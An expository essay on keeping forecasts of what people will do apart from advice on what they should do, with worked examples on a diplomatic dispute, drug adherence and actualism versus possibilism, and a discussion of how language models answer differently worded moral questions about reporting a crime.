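# Separating forecasts of what people will do from advice on what to do

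## What a forecast of behavior is and what advice is

Decision support is the use of software to help a person or an organization choose a course of action. Doctors use it to pick treatments, military staffs to plan operations, and ministries to compare policies. Much of it now runs on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then continue or answer what a user types. Users ask these systems for forecasts of what somebody will do, such as whether a patient will keep taking a drug or whether a rival state will back down in a dispute. They also ask for advice on what somebody, usually the user, should do.

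A forecast of an action and advice about it can differ. Most governments in a certain position may refuse to negotiate, even if negotiating would be right. But people often do roughly what is good for them, so a system can substitute one for the other and look competent for a long time.

### Definitions

A *forecast of behavior* gives a probability for each thing a named actor might do, such as "the government will hold firm with chance 0.8 and offer a deal with chance 0.2". It is scored only on what the actor then does, regardless of whether the action is wise or decent. One case is seldom enough to judge a forecaster. If the government offers a deal, the forecaster may have been wrong or merely unlucky. It takes many forecasts to tell, because about 80% of the events that a good forecaster gives a 0.8 chance should happen.

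A *conditional forecast* gives a probability for what others will do, or for what will result, if someone takes a stated action. An example is "if the government offers a deal, the rival will accept with probability 0.7". These forecasts are harder to check because only those about the action taken can be compared with what happened. A government that offers a deal never learns what the rival would have done if the government had held firm. An adviser whose clients always choose the same option can therefore be badly wrong about the alternatives for years.

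A *recommendation*, or *advice*, states which option the client should take, given the client's aims and the expected results of each option. The *client* is the person or body that receives the advice and makes the choice. To show that a recommendation was wrong, a critic has to find a fault in how it was reached, such as inaccurate conditional forecasts, a misunderstanding of what the client wanted, or a failure to consider a better option. A bad result is not enough, because a good gamble sometimes loses, and neither is the client's refusal to follow the advice.

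So an adviser can say to a government "you will probably hold firm, and you should offer a deal" without contradiction.

### The two quantities

Write P(a) for the chance that the actor takes action a. That is the forecast of behavior. A recommendation rests on a different quantity, the expected value of taking a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o)

Here o is a possible outcome and u(o) is its value to the client, which economists call "utility" (the U in EU). The term do(a) means that the actor brings a about by choosing it, not that someone merely learns a has happened. For each option, the adviser multiplies the value of each outcome by its chance and adds up the products, without using P(a), then recommends the option with the highest total.

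The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the "do" notation. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), he explains what goes wrong if an adviser leaves out the "do" and uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the chance of o among the cases in which a occurred. People who go to the doctor are more often seriously ill than people who stay at home. An adviser working from P(o | a) would therefore tell patients to avoid doctors to lower their chance of being ill. The same adviser would tell sailors to tamper with the barometer to lower their chance of meeting a storm.

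Philosophers disagree about whether advice should depend on what an act causes or on what it is evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a school that takes the dependence of outcomes on acts to be "causal rather than merely evidential". The rival evidential school uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given an act. Pearl thinks three decades of work on causal inference have settled the matter. The causal reading is the natural one for a client who wants to know what its action will bring about.

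### A dispute between two governments

In an invented case, a government in a dispute with a rival can either hold firm or offer a deal.

| Option | Rival's response | Chance | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | Backs down | 0.4 | 10 |
| Hold firm | Escalates | 0.6 | −20 |
| Offer a deal | Accepts | 0.7 | 5 |
| Offer a deal | Refuses | 0.3 | −2 |

The expected values are:

EU(hold firm) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−20) = −8

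EU(offer a deal) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.9

The advice is to offer a deal, and it is fairly robust to the government's values. With the same chances, holding firm would come out ahead only if the government rated escalation above about −1.8, which is milder than a refused offer. Past leaders in this government's position, however, held firm 80% of the time. Without other information, 0.8 is therefore a reasonable forecast of the probability that this government will hold firm.

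*Forecast used as advice* is the error of recommending an option because people usually take it. Suppose the government asks for advice from a system trained on the decisions of those past leaders. Holding firm is the most common decision in its training data, so the system recommends it. If the government follows this advice, it loses 10.9 points of expected value.

*Ideal used as forecast* is the error of predicting that people will do what they ought to do. Escalation would presumably hurt the rival as well, so an adviser might reason that a sensible rival will back down and put the chance of that at 0.9. The expected value of holding firm is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, which beats 2.9, so the adviser again recommends holding firm. If p is the chance that the rival backs down, holding firm is worth 30p − 20, and the advice flips when p passes about 0.76. The adviser's formula and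 arithmetic are correct, but the rival's real chance of backing down is still 0.4, so the government takes a gamble worth −8, believing it is worth 7.

Both errors lead to the same advice here, "hold firm." A client who sees only that advice cannot tell which error produced it, or whether there was an error.

The table also leaves out options. The government might hold firm in public and offer a deal in private, and that option needs its own conditional forecast because the chances already in the table don't determine how the rival would respond. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) makes the general point that nobody can deduce the probabilities when an actor does both A and B from the probabilities under A and those under B.

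### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive theories

Research on decision making drew related distinctions long before language models. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky distinguish descriptive theories of how people choose, normative theories of how an idealized, fully rational person would choose, and prescriptive theories of how to help actual people make better choices. A descriptive theory has to fit observed choices, a normative theory has to be an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a prescriptive theory has to help people choose better. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky point out that an argument against a normative theory need not count against a descriptive one.

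In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Treatment B was preferred by 37% when the figures gave the number of patients who survived, and by 61% when the same figures were given as deaths. A descriptive theory has to account for this difference, but the usual normative theory doesn't allow it, since the information is identical. Someone advising a patient has to decide which figures to show. Showing both may not be neutral, because people who saw both chose much as those who saw only the deaths did.

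A forecast of behavior is descriptive, while a recommendation is prescriptive and rests on an expected-value rule from normative theory. Good advice sometimes agrees with the forecast. Bell and colleagues imagine an adviser who tells certain clients to keep behaving as they normally do because they are doing well. An adviser uses a forecast as advice when the reason for recommending an option is that people are likely to choose it. The same recommendation can be sound if the adviser has compared the options.

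Economists often predict that people will act rationally, using a normative model in which each agent maximizes expected value as a first approximation to real behavior. Bell and colleagues report that economists defend this by arguing that if behavior strayed too far from the model, a few individuals would exploit the gap, others would learn, and the economy would settle near the predicted state. The argument is plausible for a market with thousands of traders, but it gives little reason to expect one rival government to act rationally in one crisis, where nobody has the time or the means to correct a foolish decision by profiting from it.

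The same paper acknowledges that even human analysts find it hard to keep the parts of the calculation separate. A client's feelings about an outcome can affect the probability he gives it, and a client who already favors an action may adjust both his probabilities and his values to support it. For example, a government that wants to hold firm will readily believe a probability of 0.9.

Bell and colleagues call it a myth that clients already have values such as 10 and −20 in their heads. The analyst has to build the values up with the client, one simple comparison at a time. In the dispute, the analyst might ask at what odds the government would swap a certain deal for a gamble between the rival's backing down and escalation. With the values in the table, the break-even point is five chances in six that the rival backs down (30 × 5/6 − 20 = 5). A government that would take the gamble at even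 odds has different values, and may need different advice on the same forecasts.

### What people do and what people approve of

Social psychologists make a similar distinction between *descriptive norms*, which are what most people do, and *injunctive norms*, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, observe that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

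Littering can change even when people's disapproval of it does not. In a hospital parking garage, researchers put a handbill under each car's windshield wiper and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. Every two hours they switched the floor between clean and covered with wrappers and cups. When the garage was clean, 11% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% when it was littered. When a passer-by working for the researchers had just dropped a handbill, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 6% in the clean garage and 54% in the littered one. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would have wrongly predicted the same rate for both conditions. *Social Norms*, a chapter in an open textbook from FORRT, reports that a 2021 replication also found that the surroundings influenced littering.

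Descriptive norms also explain why it is so tempting to use a forecast as advice. According to Cialdini and colleagues, they influence people because people infer that "if everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do", and copying others is often an efficient way to choose well. Past leaders may have known something useful, but whether the present client should be guided by their habit depends on why they had it.

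Suppose the record covers 100 disputes, 64 with weak rivals and 36 with strong ones. When a government holds firm, weak rivals back down nine times in ten and strong rivals four times in ten. The leaders could tell weak rivals from strong ones, and they held firm against all 64 weak rivals and 16 of the strong ones, which gives the 80%. The rival backed down in 64 of those 80 disputes, a rate of 0.8. An adviser who takes that rate from a record that omits the rival's strength will value holding firm at 4 and recommend it. Had the leaders held firm in all 100 disputes, the rate would have been 0.72 and the value 1.6, already less than the 2.9 from offering a deal. Today's rival is strong, which is why the rate in the table is 0.4.

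The rival's strength is a *confounder*: it affects both the action and the outcome. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that when such a cause is unobserved or uncontrolled, the result to expect from choosing an action differs from the average result among those who happened to take it. The leaders' habit was mostly good, but it is bad advice for this client.

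Everyday language further blurs the distinction between what people do and what they should do. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2016), asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Some respondents estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and some said what amount was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal amount. For international conflicts in a decade, they were 19.3, 1.6 and 4.8. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal on 14 of the 20 quantities. One exception was the delay at a doctor's appointment, where respondents put the normal delay at 18.5 minutes, slightly longer than the average of 17.8.

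In a further experiment the researchers invented a hunting tool and showed participants 100 pictures of it in different lengths, each with a grade for how well it hunted. Participants who then had to produce a "normal" one drifted toward the best-graded length as well as toward the average length. Those who had to produce an "average" one did not drift toward the best length at all, and if anything moved away from it. So people can keep the statistics apart from the ideal when the question calls for it. (Bear and Knobe use "prescriptive" for the ideal, which is not how Bell and colleagues use it.)

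Keller (2025) instead reads "normal" as having two senses, one statistical and one normative. This could produce some of the same averages if some respondents had one sense in mind and some the other. Either reading has much the same consequence for anyone who writes questions for a decision-support system: it is unclear whether "What would a government normally do here?" calls for a forecast or a standard.

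### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a *base model*, which only predicts text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true continuation would have received a higher probability. After an enormous number of repetitions, the base model can continue almost any document plausibly. It is awkward to consult, though, because it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

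*Post-training* turns the model into one that responds to users. Developers train the model on sample conversations with good replies. They also collect judgments about which of two replies is better and adjust the model toward the preferred kind. They often train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming. The result is a *post-trained model*. Some papers, including *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), call it an "aligned" model.

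The text prediction stage rewards a continuation for matching what the writer really wrote, while the preference training stage rewards a reply that judges approve of. This moves the target from something like a descriptive norm toward an injunctive one. The change may cause *normative bias*, a tendency for the model's forecasts to shift toward behavior that people approve of. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues found that base models usually predicted people's moves in repeated games better than post-trained versions did. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reports that numbers the post-trained model GPT-4 gave without reasoning first leaned toward the ideal. This is weak support, because many of those numbers were near 3 whatever the question, even when it was about calories in a day.

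A base model also gives a skewed picture of how people behave, because it learns how often things occur in text. People write much more about disputes that ended in war than about disputes that died down.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models human decisions as pattern completion, much like a language model continuing a text. If people decide by producing whatever fits the situation, predicting a choice and making one start to look like the same operation. But the theory explains how people arrive at an answer, and doesn't change how that answer is tested. For example, a government may decide to hold firm by completing a familiar pattern, but its rival will still back down only four times in ten.

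## Deciding which forecasts may count in the advice

Leaving forecasts of behavior out of advice would make it worse, because the result of almost any option depends on what people do. A shop that cuts its prices, for example, gains little if its competitors cut theirs the next day. To avoid using forecasts as advice, an adviser has to sort them by whose action each one predicts and, if the action is the client's own, by whether the client is choosing it now or will choose it later.

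### What other people will do

Advice should take into account forecasts of what other actors will do. In the expected-value formula, these forecasts are part of P(o | do(a)), because the outcome o includes how those actors respond. Political feasibility is one such forecast, since a minister choosing between two bills needs to know which one parliament would pass. The adviser must not assume that people will act as they should. A cyclist nearing a junction where drivers often run the red light should slow down, even though the drivers are in the wrong.

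Each of these forecasts has to be conditional on an option. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives the reason in a line of algebra. If the chance of an event A depends on whether the client does H, then

P(A) = P(A | H) · P(H) + P(A | not H) · (1 − P(H))

so anyone who gives a single overall probability for A has implicitly given one for the client's own choice. In the dispute between two governments, an analyst could correctly report a 48% chance of escalation, which is the 60% chance if the government holds firm times the 80% chance that it does. The government could not tell from this figure that all of the risk comes from holding firm.

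### The choice the client is making now

For Spohn, the rule against overall probabilities for events that depend on the client's choice follows from the broader principle that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the decision maker is choosing among. He argues that such probabilities are unnecessary because a person deciding what to do needs to know only what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then takes the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", so the act's probability, P(a), does not appear in the formula for expected value.

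Spohn adds an argument about betting. We usually measure how likely a person thinks an event is by finding the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a diner slightly prefers red wine to white, and a friend offers her a bet that costs $1 and pays $10 if she orders white. If a gain of $9 matters more to her than the wine, she takes the bet and orders white. Otherwise she refuses. Her choice doesn't depend on how likely she thought she was to order white, so the bet cannot measure that likelihood.

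The philosopher Isaac Levi makes a related argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He imagines someone who can choose *a* or *b* and prefers *a*. She is offered a bet that pays a fixed sum if she chooses *a*. She should be willing to pay any price up to that sum, because she can choose *a* and collect. If her betting odds measure her probabilities, she is certain that she will choose *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi allows that a deliberator can coherently have probabilities for her own options, but he thinks she cannot use them to calculate expected values and that they are of no other use to her.

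Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects this whole line of thought. He argues that people who are still deciding are uncertain what they will do, and probability is the standard way to express uncertainty. They also have plenty of evidence, including their own past choices and those of similar people. If anything, they know more than onlookers, since they can notice a slight inclination that nobody else sees. Hájek imagines someone torn between two job offers when one university raises its salary by $10,000. She would naturally think she was now more likely to take that job, even though she was still deciding.

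He replies to the betting arguments that a bet can change what it is supposed to measure. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he might lie awake. He also rejects Levi's premise that a rational person must be certain she will choose rationally. And even if she is certain she will choose the red wine, she is still able to choose the white.

Hájek seems right that a client can have a probability for her own choice, but that does not make the probability a reason for choosing anything. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the dispute as being about whether a person who is deliberating may rationally take such predictions into account, and this is the version that matters for advice. Hájek also quotes the philosopher Huw Price, who summarizes Judea Pearl as holding that there is evidence about how people will choose but that they should ignore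 it when choosing. An adviser can accept Pearl's position without settling whether the probabilities exist.

Hájek lists several theories in which the client's probabilities for her own acts enter the calculation. In one, by Brian Skyrms, a person starts with a probability for each option, works out the expected values, raises the probability of every option that beats the status quo, and repeats this until she settles. Some accounts of games likewise assume that all the players know each player's probabilities, including their own. The practical case is a rival who has already prepared for the client's usual move. The adviser must allow for that preparation because it changes what each option would lead to. But it is a fact about the rival, so the adviser can include it with the other forecasts about the rival.

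The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) retells an example from the philosopher Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) that illustrates what can happen when an adviser treats the client's present choices as settled. A driver is behind a slow truck in a tunnel where changing lanes is illegal. She is about to change lanes, and she is not going to accelerate. Changing lanes disrupts traffic, and disrupts it more if she doesn't speed up. If she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck.

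An adviser who takes the driver's lane change as given will tell her to accelerate, while one who takes her speed as given will tell her to stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she hits the truck. An adviser can avoid this by comparing complete options, each specifying both lane and speed. The best of these is to stay in the lane and not accelerate. Decision-support software could make the same mistake if it filled in part of a plan with what the client usually does and then optimized the rest.

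### Predicting a ruling and making one

Lawyers have argued about a similar question for more than a century. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". This definition suits a lawyer advising a client. A tenant deciding whether to settle with her landlord needs to know how likely the court is to evict her. That forecast belongs in the advice because it is about what someone other than the tenant will do.

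The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Holmes's account does not fit the judge. A judge who punishes someone for breaking a rule treats the rule as her reason, not as a statement that judges are likely to punish such people, though a spectator might see it that way. If she asked what the law required and was told "you will probably evict", she would still have to decide the case.

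In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) discuss a tennis match in which a player challenges a line call and the electronic system Hawk-Eye has to settle it. While everyone waits, a spectator can ask the phone assistant Siri for an opinion. But if Siri only predicts Hawk-Eye's ruling, it is not part of the umpiring, however accurate the prediction. Liu and Price compare a person who is deciding what to do with a system that is still updating, whose old reading may remain on record but which nobody should rely on. They think the disagreement with Hájek is partly about whether to call such a suspended reading a probability.

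The judge can still use some forecasts about other people, such as whether a higher court would overturn her. She can also follow earlier rulings because the law requires her to follow precedent. But she should not evict the tenant because a program trained on past cases gives eviction a probability of 0.85. That output could be useful to the tenant's lawyer, but presenting it to the judge as a recommendation would be using a forecast as advice.

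### What the client will do later

It is harder to decide whether forecasts of the client's own later behavior may count. The client will be free to choose when the time comes but isn't choosing yet, and today's best option may depend on that later choice.

Philosophers usually discuss this through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Goldman devised and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in an influential 1986 paper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a weaker reader and gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student gets no job. The professor is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would not write them.

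*Actualists* say that she should decline, because they judge each act by what would actually happen if she did it. *Possibilists* say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her and only her own later choice would keep her from completing it.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can bring about the worst result. The professor agrees, as possibilism says she ought to, but never writes the comments, and the student ends up with no job. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she is not going to write the comments.

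Critics object that actualism lets people escape their duties by being bad enough. On this view, the professor has no duty to help the student because she is the sort of person who wouldn't. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody, but actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one.

Jackson and Pargetter accept a version of actualism on which both answers are right. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes them as saying that the professor "ought to say no" and also ought to "say yes and then write". She cannot do both, but if she did say yes and write, saying yes would no longer lead to nothing, and her reason for saying no would disappear. On their view, she should say no when the question is only whether to say yes or no, but she should say yes and write when the options cover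 the whole period. A second post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes them as saying that the right set of options depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to".

If the professor asked a friend who knew her well for advice, the friend should surely tell her to decline, and some philosophers take this as evidence for actualism. The possibilist Fred Feldman replied that giving advice is an act, which the friend should perform as well as she can, and that the best advice is sometimes false. He imagined a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

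Feldman's reply may save possibilism as a theory of duty, but it would be a poor policy for a decision-support system. A client who knows that the system picks its statements for their effect can no longer take them at face value. Timmerman offers a more open alternative, a separate practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account and may require her to do something wrong now to stop her doing something worse later. An adviser could give both answers and explain how they fit together, for example by saying, "The best thing would be to agree and write the comments, but if you won't write them, you should decline."

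The objection to possibilism seems more serious for advice, since the student needs a job whether or not the professor deserves blame. An adviser can recommend that the professor decline without excusing her. But the objection to actualism also matters in practice, because an adviser who expects failure too readily will steer people away from the best option when they would have managed it.

Whether a forecast of the client's later act should count in the advice depends largely on whether she can settle that act now. Suppose the professor would fail to write the comments only because she would agree insincerely, and a sincere decision today would get them written. Goldman's later view is that she should then agree and write them. The forecast that she won't is just a forecast of a choice she is making now. If no decision today would change what she does next month, she has to plan around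 her later self much as she would around another person. If the client is a government or a company, the later decision may be another person's, since a minister can rarely bind her successor.

### A drug that most patients stop taking

Suppose a daily drug cures 90% of the patients who take it as directed and 10% of those who don't. Only 40% of patients will keep taking it. Of all the patients who start on the drug, the share cured is

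0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

A single dose of another drug, given in the clinic, cures 70%.

A possibilist adviser recommends the daily drug to any patient who can take it, because 90% is better than 70%. An actualist adviser who knows only that 40% of patients persist recommends the single dose, because 70% is better than 42%. Assuming the single dose works equally well for everybody, the cures per 100 patients are as follows.

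| Patients | Cured by the daily drug | Cured by the single dose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who would keep taking the daily drug | 36 | 28 |
| 60 who would stop | 6 | 42 |
| All 100 | 42 | 70 |

Giving everyone the single dose cures 28 more people overall, but eight fewer of the 40 reliable patients recover. An actualist who could tell the two groups apart would give the daily drug to the reliable patients and the single dose to the rest, and 78 would recover.

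Usually the adviser has only a probability that a given patient will persist. Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, propose weighing that probability directly. They consider a doctor who has to give a patient two shots, which together would cure him, though the first alone would harm him. If the first shot alone would kill him and he could live with the illness, most people's intuition is that a doctor who won't give the second shot shouldn't give the first. If he will die tomorrow without treatment, it seems that she should give it. Actualism gets only the first case right, and possibilism only the second. An adviser who weighs the chance of follow-through against the stakes can get both right. Cohen and Timmerman base their proposal on the view that there are no settled facts about what free people will do, but an adviser can use the method without holding that view, because she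 doesn't know what the patient will do.

If p is the chance that a particular patient keeps taking the daily drug, her chance of a cure is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This exceeds the single dose's 70% cure rate only when p is above 0.75. The 40% figure is well below that, so the single dose is the better choice when the adviser knows nothing more about the patient. If the single dose cured only 30%, the threshold would drop to 0.25 and the daily drug would be the better choice.

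An adviser can give the patient both figures: "The daily drug cures 90% of people who take it every day, but most people stop, and only 42% of those who start it are cured. The single dose cures 70%. I'd suggest the single dose unless you are at least 75% sure that you would keep going." The patient knows things about herself that the adviser does not, but she may overestimate how likely she is to keep going, and so use an ideal as a forecast. It would help to ask whether she kept taking the last drug she had to take daily.

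The adviser should also look for ways to change the forecast. If a weekly phone call raised the share who persist to 80%, the daily drug would cure 74%, more than the single dose. A strict possibilist has no reason to recommend the call, at least to a patient who can take the drug every day without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar weakness in possibilism. It permits a selfish man to play video games all evening, even if reading instead would have led him to give to charity, because he could play the games and still give. The adviser may also be able to start everybody on the daily drug and give the single dose to those who stop. If the late dose works as well as an early one, that cures 78%, and nobody has to predict who will stop.

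These calculations assume that no confounder explains part of the gap between 90% and 10%. If people who take their pills faithfully also eat better and see their doctors sooner, persuading an unreliable patient to keep taking her pills would help her less than calculated.

### When common practice is evidence

A record of what people usually do in the client's position is a forecast of the client's choice, and it should not count in the advice on that basis. But ignoring it would be rash, because it can be relevant to the advice in other ways.

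Sometimes an option is good because other people choose it. It is best to drive on the right where everyone else does, and a hospital may do well to use the same record format as its neighbors even if another format is technically better. In these cases, common practice matters because it helps predict what others will do. The adviser needs to know what those particular people will do, and national averages are little help to a hospital whose neighbors all use a less common format.

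Common practice can also reflect knowledge that the adviser lacks. A calculation that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century shows how strong this evidence can be. If 101 people choose between two options and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time, though its unanimity makes the record look more impressive. If they choose independently but a shared mistaken belief lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

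An adviser should find out how a common practice arose. It deserves weight if many people adopted it independently, saw how their choices turned out and could change course, and if their aims and circumstances were like the client's. A farming region's usual planting date may well meet these conditions, although a change in the climate would weaken the case for it. The choice of pension fund often doesn't meet them, because many employees stay with whichever fund the enrollment form preselects and may not learn for thirty years whether it was a good one. Some professional investors may hold what their peers hold because they would lose their jobs for being wrong alone, a risk that a private client does not share.

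When a common practice reflects knowledge, the adviser should use it to revise the conditional forecasts. If most farmers plant later than the adviser would recommend, the adviser may have underestimated the risk of frost. Once the adviser has corrected the forecasts, giving late planting extra weight because it is popular would count the same evidence twice.

### A sorting procedure

1. Write down who the client is, what the client is choosing now, and the complete options, including any that combine several acts.
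2. If a forecast predicts what somebody else will do, use it. Get a separate figure for each of the client's options.
3. If it predicts the choice the client is making now, leave it out of the comparison. If others expect that choice and have prepared for it, include their preparations under step 2.
4. If it predicts what the client will do later, ask whether a decision or some practical help today could change it. Add any such measure as an option. Then weigh each option by the chance of follow-through, and tell the client what full follow-through would achieve.
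5. If it comes from a record of what people in the client's position usually do, find out why they do it. Use the record to correct the conditional forecasts if those people had relevant knowledge, and give their choice no weight beyond that.

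## Wording the question so that the model answers the right one

Everyday questions about decisions tend to omit whose behavior the model should predict, whom it is advising, which aims the advice should serve or which options are open. The model then has to guess, and its answer may not show what it guessed.

### Three common wordings

"What would a president do?" may be a request for a prediction, in which case the question needs to specify which president and by when. It may also mean "What would a good president do?", much as people ask what a decent neighbor would do. The answer "A president would consult Congress first" fits both meanings. A reader who takes it as a forecast will expect a consultation, while one who takes it as advice will assume the model compared the alternatives.

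The prompt "You are the minister, what do you do?" assigns the model a role, and to play it faithfully the model should do what this minister would do, mistakes included. That answer suits an opposition party trying to guess her next move. But a minister who types the same words probably wants to know what she should do.

"What is the next step?" doesn't say who would take the step, so it could be a request for a forecast or for advice. If a supplier has missed two deliveries, buyers may usually send a warning letter next, while this buyer would do better to find another supplier. The contract may also prescribe a step, and a user who asks what the contract says wants neither a forecast nor advice.

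| Common wording | Rewritten as a forecast | Rewritten as a request for advice |
|---|---|---|
| What would a president do? | Congress has sent President Lee the road bill. By Friday, will she sign it, veto it or do something else? Give a probability for each. | Advise President Lee on the road bill. She wants fewer road deaths and, after that, lower spending. Should she sign it or veto it, or is there a better option? Compare the likely results. |
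| You are the minister, what do you do? | What will the housing minister announce on Monday: a rent cap, a building subsidy, no new policy or something else? Give a probability for each, whether or not the choice would be wise. | I am the housing minister. I want rents to rise more slowly without losing any homes. Should I choose a rent cap, a building subsidy, no new policy or something better? Give your reasons. |
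| What is the next step? | Out of 100 buyers whose supplier has missed two deliveries, how many will send a warning letter within a month, how many will switch suppliers, and how many will do neither? | We need these parts by June at the lowest cost. Should we send the supplier a warning letter, switch suppliers or do something else? Compare the likely results. |

Each forecast in the table has a named actor or group, a deadline and a full set of outcomes, so someone can check it later. The requests for advice have a client and aims instead. Both columns include "something else". A forecaster needs it because the probabilities have to add up to one, and an adviser needs it because the client may have missed the best option.

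### "Is it right?", "Do people?" and "Do you?"

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much a model's answer can change when only the short question at the end of the prompt changes. The researchers described someone who witnesses a crime and has some relationship to the culprit, then asked "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

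The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a travel budget by $20,000. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Varying the descriptions produced 1,296 prompts, 432 for each question. The researchers gave them to six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B.

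For every model, the median rate of "yes" answers to "Is it right to report?" was above 0.9. The models answered "yes" to "Do people report?" only about half the time, more often for serious crimes and less often when the witness was close to the offender. For "Do you report?", the average rate was again above 0.9. In one case, the witness's best friend was burgling a house. The model o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that people don't report in such a case because loyalty may override the impulse to report.

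The rate of about 0.5 is the share of prompts to which the models answered "yes", not a forecast that half of all witnesses report. If a model takes "Do people report?" to mean "Do most people report?" and expects 40% of witnesses to report a certain crime, it should answer "no" every time. A question about rates would give a number that someone could check. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses such a question to have models predict their own conduct, asking "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take a certain action. Some versions also include an instruction to say how the model would really act rather than what the questioner might want to hear.

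"Is it right to report?" has a different weakness, because a "yes" doesn't tell the witness what to do. Reporting a friend for padding a $20 receipt may be right in the sense that nobody could object to it, but keeping quiet may be acceptable too, and the witness may have a better option, such as persuading the friend to pay the money back.

"Do you report?" is the most ambiguous of the three questions. The researchers treat it as asking for the model's own decision, but a model could also read it as a request for advice or an instruction to play the witness. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to it only 82% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the other two. The paper attributes unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but it would be odd for those to affect one question so much more than the others. Perhaps the question made little sense when put to a language model, because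 a language model has no best friend.

### Whether the gap is a defect

A model can predict that most people wouldn't report their brother for a serious assault and still advise a witness to report theirs, without contradicting itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* calls this kind of difference between models' predictions and decisions an inconsistency, and argues that it makes for advice that "can feel detached from the way people actually reason and act". Changing the model so that its decisions followed its predictions would be worse. It would then be using a forecast as advice, telling witnesses to keep quiet because other witnesses do.

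A stronger argument in the paper's discussion is that some moral traditions give weight to duties that come with a particular relationship, so a model that almost always favors reporting may be applying too narrow a standard. That may well be true, but the models' predictions can't establish it. One man may protect his brother out of a loyalty he would defend to anyone, and another may do so because he is afraid of his. A forecaster would predict that both men stay silent, even though an adviser should treat the two cases very differently.

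Closeness to the culprit can also change the consequences of reporting. A witness who reports a relative may lose the family's support, and one who knows the culprit well may be able to talk him into confessing. Good advice would take these possibilities into account even if the adviser gave no weight to loyalty itself. So the models' steady "yes" could be a fault, though a yes-or-no answer to a one-sentence story gives them little room to do better.

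The gap would clearly be a defect if the user wanted a forecast. Suppose a town wants to predict how many crimes its residents will report, so it has a model play each resident and answer "Do you report?" If more than 90% of the answers are yes, they probably reflect what residents should do rather than what they will do, and the town would expect far too many reports.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot assess how accurate the predictions are without data on human behavior in its scenarios. Its human check compares the models' predictions of what people *do* with four annotators' judgments of what *should* be reported in 80 of the scenarios. The models ranked the cases in much the same order as the annotators, although their rates were off by about a quarter on average. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the predictions were right, because the annotators weren't describing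 behavior. All four annotators gave the same answer in only 61% of cases.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. The researchers also tried four post-trained versions of OLMo, a family of open models. One answered that people report in 75% of cases and that reporting is right in 58%. For another, those figures were 11% and 84%, and its answers to "Do you report?" fell in between, at 53%. So someone using a new model can't assume that a question about "you" will produce either a forecast or advice.

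### Average, ideal and the first number that comes to mind

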